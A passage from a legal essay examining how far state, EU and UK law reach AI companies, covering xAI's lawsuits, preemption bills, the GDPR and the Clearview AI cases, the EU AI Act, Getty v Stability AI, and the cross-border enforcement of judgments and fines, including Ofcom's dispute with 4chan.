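Its Colorado case, *xAI v. Weiser*, came closest to addressing how far a state's law can reach. Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026, before the act took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It argued mainly that the act interfered with its model's output, and also that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, but its argument was about equal protection.

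Colorado's legislature then replaced the act in May with a narrower law that relies more on telling people when a company uses AI to make a decision about them. The new law dropped the general duty that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked. xAI therefore got much of what it wanted from the suit without a ruling on whether a state can regulate an AI developer's work elsewhere.

In California, xAI challenged AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems they offer to Californians. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. AB 2013 would have been a good test of the commerce clause, because it covers training that may have happened entirely outside California. But the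 burden is probably too small for a *Pike* challenge, because the law requires only a published summary, which a company can write once for the whole country.

### Minnesota's nudification ban

The Minnesota case, *xAI v. Ellison*, provides the best evidence so far of what it costs an AI company to obey one state's law. Minnesota's ban on "nudification," which only one legislator voted against, forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original picture. Victims can sue, and companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

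Governor Tim Walz signed the ban on May 7, 2026, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricted free speech, made companies responsible for their users' images even when the companies had safeguards, and covered some images that people had agreed to.

Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to stop the state from enforcing Minnesota's AI nudification ban. On July 31 he denied a temporary restraining order, which would have blocked the law briefly, and on September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked it until the lawsuit ended. He found that xAI had not met the requirement for an injunction to show that it would probably suffer harm that money could not repair later. He also thought that a company that truly feared such harm would have sued sooner than three months after the governor signed the law. According to the Minnesota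 Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he added that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

xAI's own changes to its chatbot weakened its request. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions there to Grok Imagine, its image tool. xAI said that the changes had also increased its moderation of Minnesotans' image-editing requests by more than 10%.

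The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed out that xAI admitted it could disable the feature selectively. The state argued that any financial harm was therefore small and that the law was narrow because it left the rest of the product alone. PBS reported that in January, after a worldwide backlash over sexualized pictures of women and children, xAI had already said it would use geoblocking wherever such images are illegal.

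This is strong evidence that a company can comply with a law like Minnesota's in one state alone, because the company that provided it had a strong incentive to stress the difficulty. Minnesotans may still have lost some lawful images, if the extra moderation also blocked harmless requests. That is mainly a free speech objection, however, since people in other states kept the same product.

Geoblocking also depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture is. xAI's restrictions for Minnesota users would not stop someone in Iowa from uploading a photograph of a woman in Minneapolis. If Minnesota tried to penalize the company for the resulting image, it would be regulating a transaction between an Iowan and a company based elsewhere. But the woman would have been harmed in Minnesota, which gives the state a much better claim to a connection than it had over the drug makers'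 sales to wholesalers.

The company appealed on the day of the September ruling. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that puts the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts consider an appeal's chances before granting such an order, so it is a good sign for xAI, but it doesn't show whether the judges were influenced by free speech, the delay or the harm.

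If xAI argued that Minnesota's law reaches too far, the Eighth Circuit would have to follow its own decision on drug prices. That decision would probably not help xAI challenge how the law applies to users in Minnesota, because the law governs what the company offers them in the state.

### The president's order against state AI laws

Congress can end most of these disputes by passing a law that overrides state laws, known as preemption. The dormant commerce clause applies only where Congress has been silent, and Congress can also allow states to do what the clause would otherwise forbid.

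President Donald Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and encouraged agencies to explore withholding federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The department announced an AI Litigation Task Force the next month.

The order does not cancel any state's law, and a company that ignored a state AI law because of it would be taking a serious risk. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the executive branch enforces Congress's laws and cannot override a state's law without some basis in federal statute. Agencies also need Congress's authority to attach new conditions to federal funds. The Justice Department can still ask a judge to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, but the same case law applies to it as to a private company. It would have to show that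 a particular statute discriminates or imposes an excessive burden, not just that states have different rules.

The order has probably had more effect as pressure on states. A state may weaken its law to keep its federal money or to avoid fighting the Justice Department in court. The department's intervention may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, though the state had postponed its act before anyone sued.

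### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered preemption several times without enacting it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026.

The most detailed preemption proposal was the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the draft's broad definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said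 the bill would turn the leading state safety laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal rules.

The draft's line between development and use roughly separates what a developer can't easily do differently for each state from what it can. States would have lost control over training and testing but kept more control over how a service affects their residents. Congress would have settled by statute much of what a16z and its allies want judges to settle under the commerce clause.

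The definition may go further than that reasoning justifies, though, because "prior to its deployment" could also cover duties that a developer can meet cheaply, such as California's training data summary. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, called the draft as a whole the best federal safety framework for advanced AI so far. But he also thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

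In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Republican Scott Franklin of Florida. It would set national standards for transparency, audits and safety incident reporting, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. The sponsors' summary, cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules as one of the bill's aims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would still override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

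*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a Senate bill that would also override state AI laws. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

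None of these bills has become law, so an AI company still has to obey each state's rules unless a court blocks them. A federal law like the June draft would help developers avoid some state duties without moving anything. But it would do little for the Atlanta company, because California's recording law doesn't specifically regulate AI and the company records its callers after putting the assistant into service.

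## Applying another country's law: the European and British rules

If the Atlanta company starts selling its assistant to restaurants in Paris and London, the commerce clause no longer matters. Neither does most of the weighing of interests in *Kearney*, because European legislators usually write into a statute which foreign companies it covers. A French regulator deciding whether the GDPR applies to a recorded call reads Article 3 of that law, rather than comparing how much Georgia and France would each lose if its law gave way.

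This makes the answer easier to predict than it is under CIPA, whose section on recording doesn't mention calls across state lines. But terms such as "monitoring" and "used in the Union" still need interpretation, and a company that hopes to stay outside European law will mostly argue over their meaning.

### The three tests in Article 3 of the GDPR

A company has to follow the GDPR if it meets any one of three tests.

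The first test covers companies with an establishment in the EU, such as an office or subsidiary. The GDPR applies to any handling of personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. OpenAI's Irish company clearly meets this test, although most of its users' data goes to San Francisco. *Google Spain*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2014 under an earlier law with a similar rule, was a closer case. Google's Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising, and the American parent ran the search engine. The court held that the law covered the search engine anyway, because the advertising paid for it. Keeping its servers in Virginia therefore does not take a company with a European sales office outside the GDPR.

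The second test covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, even for free. It clearly covers an American company that advertises a chatbot subscription in German and prices it in euros. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough, and a tourist's call from Paris to book a table doesn't bring a restaurant in Atlanta under the GDPR. American law may protect callers more generously, since *Kearney* would probably protect someone phoning the same restaurant from Los Angeles.

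*Soriano v. Forensic News* (2021), in the English Court of Appeal, was a closer case. A man living in Britain sued an American news website that took subscriptions in pounds and euros but had only a few British and European subscribers. The court thought it arguable that the GDPR applied, so the claim could go forward.

The third test covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behavior of people inside it. It clearly covers an American advertising company that uses cookies to follow someone in Lyon from one website to the next. The most important British case on the reach of privacy law concerns the limits of this test.

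### Clearview AI and its British faces

Clearview AI, a Delaware company, copies photographs of faces from public websites, turns each face into a list of numbers, and sells searches of the resulting database to police and security agencies. An officer uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. In May 2022 Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined the company £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop using British residents' data.

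Clearview had no office or clients in Britain at that point. A few British organizations had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and made 721 searches. By 2022 its customers were in the United States and other countries outside Europe, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama.

In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner had no power over Clearview. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, but decided that data protection law did not cover services to foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). It interpreted both the GDPR and the UK GDPR, the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, because Clearview's conduct fell partly under each.

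The judges gave two reasons why Article 3 covers a company like Clearview. The first is that the company's own work counts as monitoring. Clearview argued that monitoring requires somebody to watch people or analyze what they do, and that its software only collected and sorted pictures. The Commissioner's lawyer answered with the example of a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever looks at the recording, because the hotel has made it possible to look later. Before any client asks about a person, Clearview likewise gathers and arranges material that may show that person's job, friends, children and arrests.

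The other reason is that Clearview's clients monitor people. Article 3 applies to data processing "related to" monitoring, even if someone else does the monitoring. Police forces use the search results to find people and learn about them, and Clearview keeps the database only for that purpose. The lower tribunal had already pointed out that a company could otherwise escape the law by having one firm collect the data and "outsourcing" the monitoring to another. The British judges refused to allow this method of putting another company between oneself and the regulated conduct.

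Clearview's lawyer, Anya Proops, conceded that her client would be in "grave difficulty" if the judges gave Article 3 its ordinary meaning. She argued that they should choose the narrowest tenable reading of any law that applies abroad, out of respect for other countries. She compared the case to a British ban on smoking in public places, a law with a good purpose that still left some people unprotected. The UK Supreme Court had held that the ban did not bind the Crown, and so did not protect people in state prisons from secondhand smoke. The judges replied that the legislators had expressly extended Article 3 to foreign companies, so there was no reason to strain its wording to narrow it. American courts would probably treat such a clause similarly, since their presumption against extraterritorial application gives way when a legislature has clearly said that a law applies abroad.

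The judges also rejected the argument about foreign governments. Everyone agreed that British regulators could not regulate a foreign police force. But Clearview did not claim to be the servant or agent of any government, and the judges knew of no rule that protects an independent company because it sells to a government. They saw the exchange of a photograph for search results as an ordinary transaction between two parties.

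The evidence that anyone's behavior in Britain was being monitored is the weakest part of the reasoning. The lower tribunal thought a search by foreign police would be less likely to return a British face, but it inferred that one probably had, because some clients investigate international crime. The reasoning about Clearview's own work depends less on that inference, because the company had collected the British photographs whether or not anyone searched for them.

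Keeping Britain out of such a database would be harder for a company than switching off a feature in Minnesota was for xAI. After settling a lawsuit in Illinois, Clearview tried to exclude that state by blocking photographs with location data from there. It also stopped processing faces from websites whose addresses contained words such as "Chicago". But by its own estimate only about 2% of its images had location data, so most pictures taken in Illinois could still be included. xAI only had to work out where its users were, but Clearview had no users in the place it needed to exclude.

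The ruling could also matter to developers that copy text and pictures from across the web to train general-purpose models, since they inevitably collect data about people in Britain. The definition of monitoring covers automated collection and sorting "with a view to potential subsequent use" in profiling people. A developer could argue that, unlike Clearview, it does not file its training data by person, and that it has no plan to profile anyone. That argument would be weaker for a company that sells its model to investigators.

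The Upper Tribunal decided only that the Commissioner had the power to act, and sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. Before that decision was made, the company obtained permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for October 19 to 21, 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

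Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds as described by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone itself or that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and argues that work for foreign states is exempt in any case. Privacy International says Clearview can't win without winning on the first point, because it doesn't claim any exemption for monitoring of its own. Even if the Commissioner finally wins, the fine would still have to be collected, a problem that regulators elsewhere in Europe have already had with Clearview.

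### Where the EU AI Act applies

Under Article 2, the AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It covers deployers, in the act's narrow sense of organizations that use a system, if they are in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

The Atlanta company would clearly fall under the provider rule if it sold its assistant to restaurants in Paris. Its duties would include making sure callers know they are talking to a machine. The harder case is a developer that refuses to supply Europe but whose model is sold there inside another company's product. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission took the view that if the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the company that builds the model into a product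 and sells it there counts as the model's provider. On this view, a developer can stay outside the act by giving up the European market, and the duties pass to the company that brings the model in.

Yew and colleagues suggest that deployers might move their servers out of the EU to avoid the act. This alone would not help much, because the rule for deployers depends on where the organization is, not where its servers are. A bank in Frankfurt that runs its credit-scoring model in Virginia is still a deployer in the EU.

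The bank might next hire someone else to run the system, and the output rule covers that case. Recital 22, part of the act's explanatory introduction, describes almost this arrangement. A European company sends data to a contractor abroad, whose AI system processes it and sends back only the result. The contractor never sells or uses an AI system in Europe, but the act applies because the bank uses the scores.

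The act is unclear about output that reaches Europe unexpectedly. Suppose an American consultant writes a report with an AI system and a client forwards it to a colleague in Madrid. Article 2 covers output that "is used" in the EU, which would seem to include the report. The recital refers more narrowly to output "intended to be used" there, which would exclude it. Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot change it. A court would probably still prefer the narrower reading, because the broader one would bring companies under the act through events they could neither foresee nor control.

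Companies might also disguise the output by placing a human decision-maker between the system and Europe. Yew and colleagues describe a method that needs no human. Outside the EU, AI models label the speech, pictures and sound in a video, and a simple program with fixed rules merges these labels into a single tag. Only the tag crosses the border, and European users rely on it when they search for videos. The company could argue that the tag is the output of the simple program, not of the AI system. But according to the recital, the drafters included the output rule to prevent circumvention, and a judge who read it would probably look at what produced the information in the tag.

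### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Copyright law depends much more on where the conduct happens than the GDPR or the AI Act does. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The law firm Reed Smith explains that British copyright covers only copying in the United Kingdom. In its defense, Stability said it had done all the training in two Amazon data centers in the United States.

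By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped its claim about training, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped its copyright claim over the pictures the model generated, after Stability blocked the prompts Getty had complained about.

TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Stability is registered in the UK. The company still benefited under copyright law because the outcome depended on the location of the computers, regardless of its nationality. If it had been handling personal data, its British establishment would have brought it under the UK GDPR wherever the computing took place.

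Getty made one more copyright argument, based on an old rule against a similar kind of arbitrage, in which a pirate prints books in a country where this is legal and ships them to Britain. British law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. The term includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty applied this rule to software, arguing that the model weights, which had come into Britain from abroad, would have infringed its copyright if they had been made in Britain (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

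The High Court judge, Joanna Smith, rejected the claim in November 2025 in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). She agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports, so downloading a file can count as importing it. But she held that the weights are not a copy of anything. She accepted that exposure to Getty's photographs altered the weights during training, but found that after training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

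The old rule works on pirated books because they contain the copied text. An AI developer copies photographs during training but then brings to Britain a model, which is not a copy of them. If the ruling stands, a company can train abroad on pictures it could not lawfully copy in Britain and then offer the model to the British public. Stability can benefit from this even if it chose its data centers for other reasons.

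The argument depends on the finding that the weights contain no copies, but models can memorize some of their training data. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this counted as copying under German law. Training in Virginia gives a developer little protection if the model it brings to Germany contains a copy.

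Getty won a small part of its British case. The judge found that some early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed Getty's trademarks by generating pictures with its watermarks. That claim was about what the model did for users in Britain, so the location of the training was no defense.

Getty is still suing Stability over the training in the United States, where Stability has to rely on American law, including fair use. In Britain, Getty asked the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to reverse the ruling on the weights, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty dropped the training claim before the High Court ruled, so the appeal can't settle how British law would treat a model trained in Britain.

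The EU has tried to close the same gap through the AI Act. According to Recital 106, a developer's duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the training took place. The drafters attached the duty to the sale in Europe, so they didn't have to extend copyright law to copying in America. But a photographer probably can't sue a developer for copyright infringement for breaking this rule, and it isn't settled how much an American developer's policy must cover.

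### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

A company subject to the GDPR can still influence which regulator enforces it, because the one in the country of its main establishment normally takes the lead.

A company's main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another of its European offices decides how and why it uses personal data. In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, interpreted this more strictly, saying that the central office counts only if it makes those decisions and has the power to carry them out. If managers outside the EU make them, the company has no main establishment and no lead regulator. A nominal head office in Dublin is therefore not enough, though an outsider may find it hard to tell who in a large company actually made a decision.

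The lead regulator sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, and if it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other regulators objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. Any regulator can also take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months. Choosing a friendly regulator probably helps a company more with the pace and selection of investigations than with the final result.

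Settling in Ireland after an Italian investigation had begun did not protect OpenAI from a fine. The Italian regulator opened its case in March 2023, before OpenAI had a European establishment, and fined it €15 million in December 2024, ten months after the Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data. The regulator found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and had no adequate way to check users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period.

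The Italian regulator ruled on what OpenAI had done before the Irish company took over, and sent the file to the Irish regulator to investigate any violations that were still continuing. On that view, a company that opens an office in another country gets a new regulator for what it does afterwards, but the old regulator can still rule on what it did before. OpenAI challenged the decision in a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. Unless a higher court restores the fine, OpenAI owes nothing in that case.

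Companies without a European office are exposed to every national regulator at once. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's argument was weak under the test for offering services, because Italians had been able to use its chatbot through an app. It also had no Irish office that would have allowed the Irish regulator to take over the case.

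### Private lawsuits and the Rome II Regulation

People can also sue for compensation under the GDPR, including in the country where they live. Article 3 again decides whether the law applies, so a judge hearing a Parisian's GDPR claim against the Atlanta company doesn't have to choose between France's interests and Georgia's.

For most other wrongs outside a contract, EU courts use the Rome II regulation, which generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the defendant acted somewhere else. If the assistant tells a caller in Paris that a dish contains no nuts, and the caller eats it there and falls ill, French law applies even though the software ran in Virginia. The rule has two main exceptions. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies, and a judge may use another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with it.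 Britain kept Rome II after leaving the EU.

The regulation has a separate rule for copyright, which applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. Getty could claim British protection only for what happened in Britain, so it could not choose British law for the training.

Rome II doesn't cover violations of privacy. The EU's governments could not agree on a rule, partly because publishers feared lawsuits under the law of every country where people read their articles. Each country therefore uses its own rule when someone brings a privacy claim outside the GDPR. A German court starts with the law of the place where the defendant acted, but lets the injured person choose the law of the place where the injury occurred. An English court usually applies the law of the country where the events happened or, if they happened in several countries, the law of the country where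 the most significant part of them happened.

If Rome II covered privacy, the clients in *Kearney* would probably have done better under it. The damage occurred in California, where they were speaking, so California's law would have applied without any comparison of the harm to each state's interests. That law would also have governed damages, because Rome II normally applies one law to both liability and compensation. The California court could not then have compromised by allowing an order against future recording under California's law while denying damages for past recording under Georgia's.

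Salomon could still have made two arguments. Rome II requires judges to consider, as a matter of fact, the rules of conduct in force where the defendant acted. The brokers could have pointed out that Georgia allowed the taping, and a judge might have found them less at fault. This is fairly close to the California court's concern for people who had reasonably relied on Georgia's law. Salomon could also have argued that the clients' accounts with the Atlanta office tied the whole dispute more closely to Georgia.

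Under the national rules that cover privacy, the result would depend on the court. In Germany, the clients could have chosen California's law. An English judge would have had more room to choose Georgia's, since the brokers, the recording equipment and the tapes were in Atlanta.

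## Enforcing an order or a fine against a company in another place

Suppose a California court awards damages to the people the Atlanta company recorded, and the French privacy regulator fines the company over calls to restaurants in Paris. Even if both decisions are legally correct, the company can ignore them as long as it keeps its money in Georgia and nobody there makes it pay. Georgia's courts would have to enforce the California award, but they would almost certainly refuse to enforce the French fine.

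### Judgments between American states

The US Constitution's full faith and credit clause requires each state to honor the judgments of other states' courts. A Californian who wins damages from a company can file a copy of the judgment with a Georgia court, under a simple procedure that nearly every state has adopted. The Georgia court then treats the judgment as its own, so the winner can try to collect from the company's bank account.

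Georgia's judges cannot refuse to enforce a California judgment because they dislike the result. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), two Mississippi men had gambled on cotton prices, which was illegal in Mississippi. The winner sued in Missouri and won. The US Supreme Court held that Mississippi's courts had to enforce the Missouri judgment, even if the Missouri court had made a mistake about Mississippi law. A Georgia judge who hears a recording case from the start might refuse to apply CIPA on public policy grounds, but cannot refuse to enforce a final California judgment for that reason.

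The company's main remaining defense would be that the California court had no personal jurisdiction over it. It can raise this in Georgia only if it stayed away from the California case, because a company that argued the point there and lost cannot argue it again. Staying away is risky, because if the Georgia judge decides that California did have jurisdiction, the company can no longer contest consent, confidentiality or the number of violations.

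Orders to do something, such as retrain a model, are harder to enforce in another state than awards of money. The Supreme Court said in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that states must respect each other's injunctions too, but need not use each other's methods of enforcing them. The Californians might therefore need a Georgia judge to issue a matching order.

### The exception for penalties

The full faith and credit clause does not require a state to enforce another state's penal judgments. *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) defines these narrowly. A New York law made company officers who signed false financial statements personally liable for the company's debts. Maryland's courts considered this a penalty and refused to enforce a creditor's judgment under the law. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because a law is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish a wrong against the state, and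 this one compensated a private person.

CIPA's $5,000 awards would probably pass that test, because the money goes to the person whose conversation the company recorded. But courts have refused to enforce some civil penalties that a government collects for itself. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect a judgment against a Louisiana insurer that had failed to file required reports. In 2011, Nevada's highest court refused to enforce a California judgment for civil penalties that the city of Oakland had won against a billboard company. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on a modern civil penalty of this kind, and a state may always choose to enforce one.

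A victim could enforce an award under Minnesota's nudification ban across the country, but the state might be unable to collect its own penalties of up to $500,000 per violation through another state's courts. This gap matters little for a large AI company, because it has property or paying customers almost everywhere, and a state can usually seize money that its residents owe the company. The gap matters more for a small company that has no property or paying customers in the state.

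### Judgments and fines between countries

Countries have no general duty, like full faith and credit, to enforce each other's judgments. Each decides for itself which ones to enforce, unless a treaty or, within the EU, a regulation governs the question. Most American states, including Georgia, have adopted a uniform act under which their courts normally enforce a foreign judgment for money if the foreign court had jurisdiction and gave both sides a fair hearing. The courts can refuse if the judgment offends public policy.

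The act excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. Courts traditionally refuse to collect these for a foreign government, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". A fine is an exercise of a government's power over the people it governs, and a court that collected a foreign fine would be using its own government's power to enforce it. A Parisian who won compensation from the Atlanta company would therefore have a reasonable chance of collecting it in Georgia, but the French regulator would have almost no chance of collecting a fine there.

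### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, the face-search company, shows how much this rule can protect a company. European regulators have fined it repeatedly.

| Regulator | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain's Information Commissioner | May 2022 | £7,552,800 |
| Greece's data protection authority | July 2022 | €20 million |
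| France's data protection authority | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France's data protection authority | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Dutch data protection authority | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it. When France fined the company in 2022, its chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, replied that it had no clients or premises there and was not subject to EU privacy law, according to Fortune (2024). Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so can no longer appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Its failure to contest a fine of that size suggests that it did not expect to pay.

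The fines don't seem to have slowed Clearview down. The Dutch regulator put Clearview's database at more than 30 billion photographs in 2024, according to the law firm Hunton. A year later the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to the privacy group noyb.

To add pressure, the Dutch regulator attached four orders to its fine, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties for disobeying them, and began to investigate whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. The technology news site DIGIT quoted the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as arguing that directors are already liable if they know about a violation, could stop it and choose not to.

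In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Some violations of data protection law are crimes in Austria, and prosecutors can use procedures that data protection authorities lack, including cross-border ones. Convicted executives could face prison, particularly if they traveled to Europe. The complaint is only a request, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

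Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview has fought its fine in court. It has told the Court of Appeal that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That claim is hard to reconcile with its record in the EU, where it has ignored regulators' orders and stayed in business. British authorities would also have trouble enforcing a deletion order on servers in the United States.

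### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which imposes duties on websites with British users. One of its targets is 4chan, an American message board with no staff, servers or other presence abroad. But 4chan advertised more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that over 7% of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people.

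In April 2025, Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. 4chan didn't provide it, and in October Ofcom fined the company £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it added £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to check users' ages before they could see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists further daily penalties that could have added £48,000 by June 1, for a possible total of £594,000.

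4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., in August 2025. They asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the act to them, arguing mainly that its demands violated their First Amendment right to free speech. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on September 15, 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The law makes an exception for commercial activity, but the judge found that Ofcom was acting as a regulator (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

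The ruling was a limited win for Ofcom. The judge wrote that the websites had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". If Ofcom asks an American court to collect its fines, 4chan can still raise the First Amendment as a defense. The judge added that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and don't have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they are not binding, but they agree with the traditional rule.

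On October 20 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money". 4chan's lawyer, Byrne, calls this an admission of defeat in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026). But Dawes was speaking only about the money, and Ofcom can still ask a British court to order internet providers to block 4chan. It does not seem to have done so yet, and Byrne says his client is ready to accept a block.

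4chan is not unusual among the providers Ofcom has fined. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Most of the 11 were small foreign services. Griffiths wrote that some had deliberately arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating where the company register requires little information. This form of jurisdictional arbitrage is meant to prevent a fine from being collected rather than to avoid being subject to the law.

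His letter also describes a gap in Ofcom's powers. Ofcom can seek a blocking order only while a service is still breaking the rules, not just because a fine is unpaid. A company can therefore block British users, leave the fine unpaid and face no further consequence. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes testimony that four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three were carrying on unchanged. Ofcom has asked Parliament to consider allowing blocking orders over unpaid fines.

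Counting only the money collected understates what the act has achieved. Ofcom's purpose is to protect British users, so it partly succeeded when the four sites left Britain. A pornography provider also introduced age checks when Ofcom fined it £730,000 in September 2026, which was another partial success (Ofcom, 2026).

### American laws against foreign regulators

In the SPEECH Act of 2010, Congress barred American courts from enforcing a foreign libel judgment unless the judgment is consistent with the First Amendment or the defendant would also have lost under American law.

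Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, so that Americans could sue foreign regulators over orders that censor them. Byrne is campaigning for the GRANITE Act.

The bills would give 4chan the right to sue that Judge Contreras refused it. But a company that won would then have to collect from a foreign government, whose property in the United States has its own legal protection, so it might have as much trouble collecting as Ofcom does now. The bills would probably matter more as a deterrent. They are also aimed at censorship, so they might not cover a fine over how an AI company tested a model or handled recordings.

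### What a regulator can use instead

A regulator that cannot reach a company's property can still put pressure on it through people and businesses within reach.

The most powerful method is to block the company's access to the market. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had refused to take down accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Within six weeks X had appointed a representative, complied with the court's orders and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Blocking worked because X wanted its Brazilian users back. It would be a much weaker threat to Clearview in Europe, where the company has no users.

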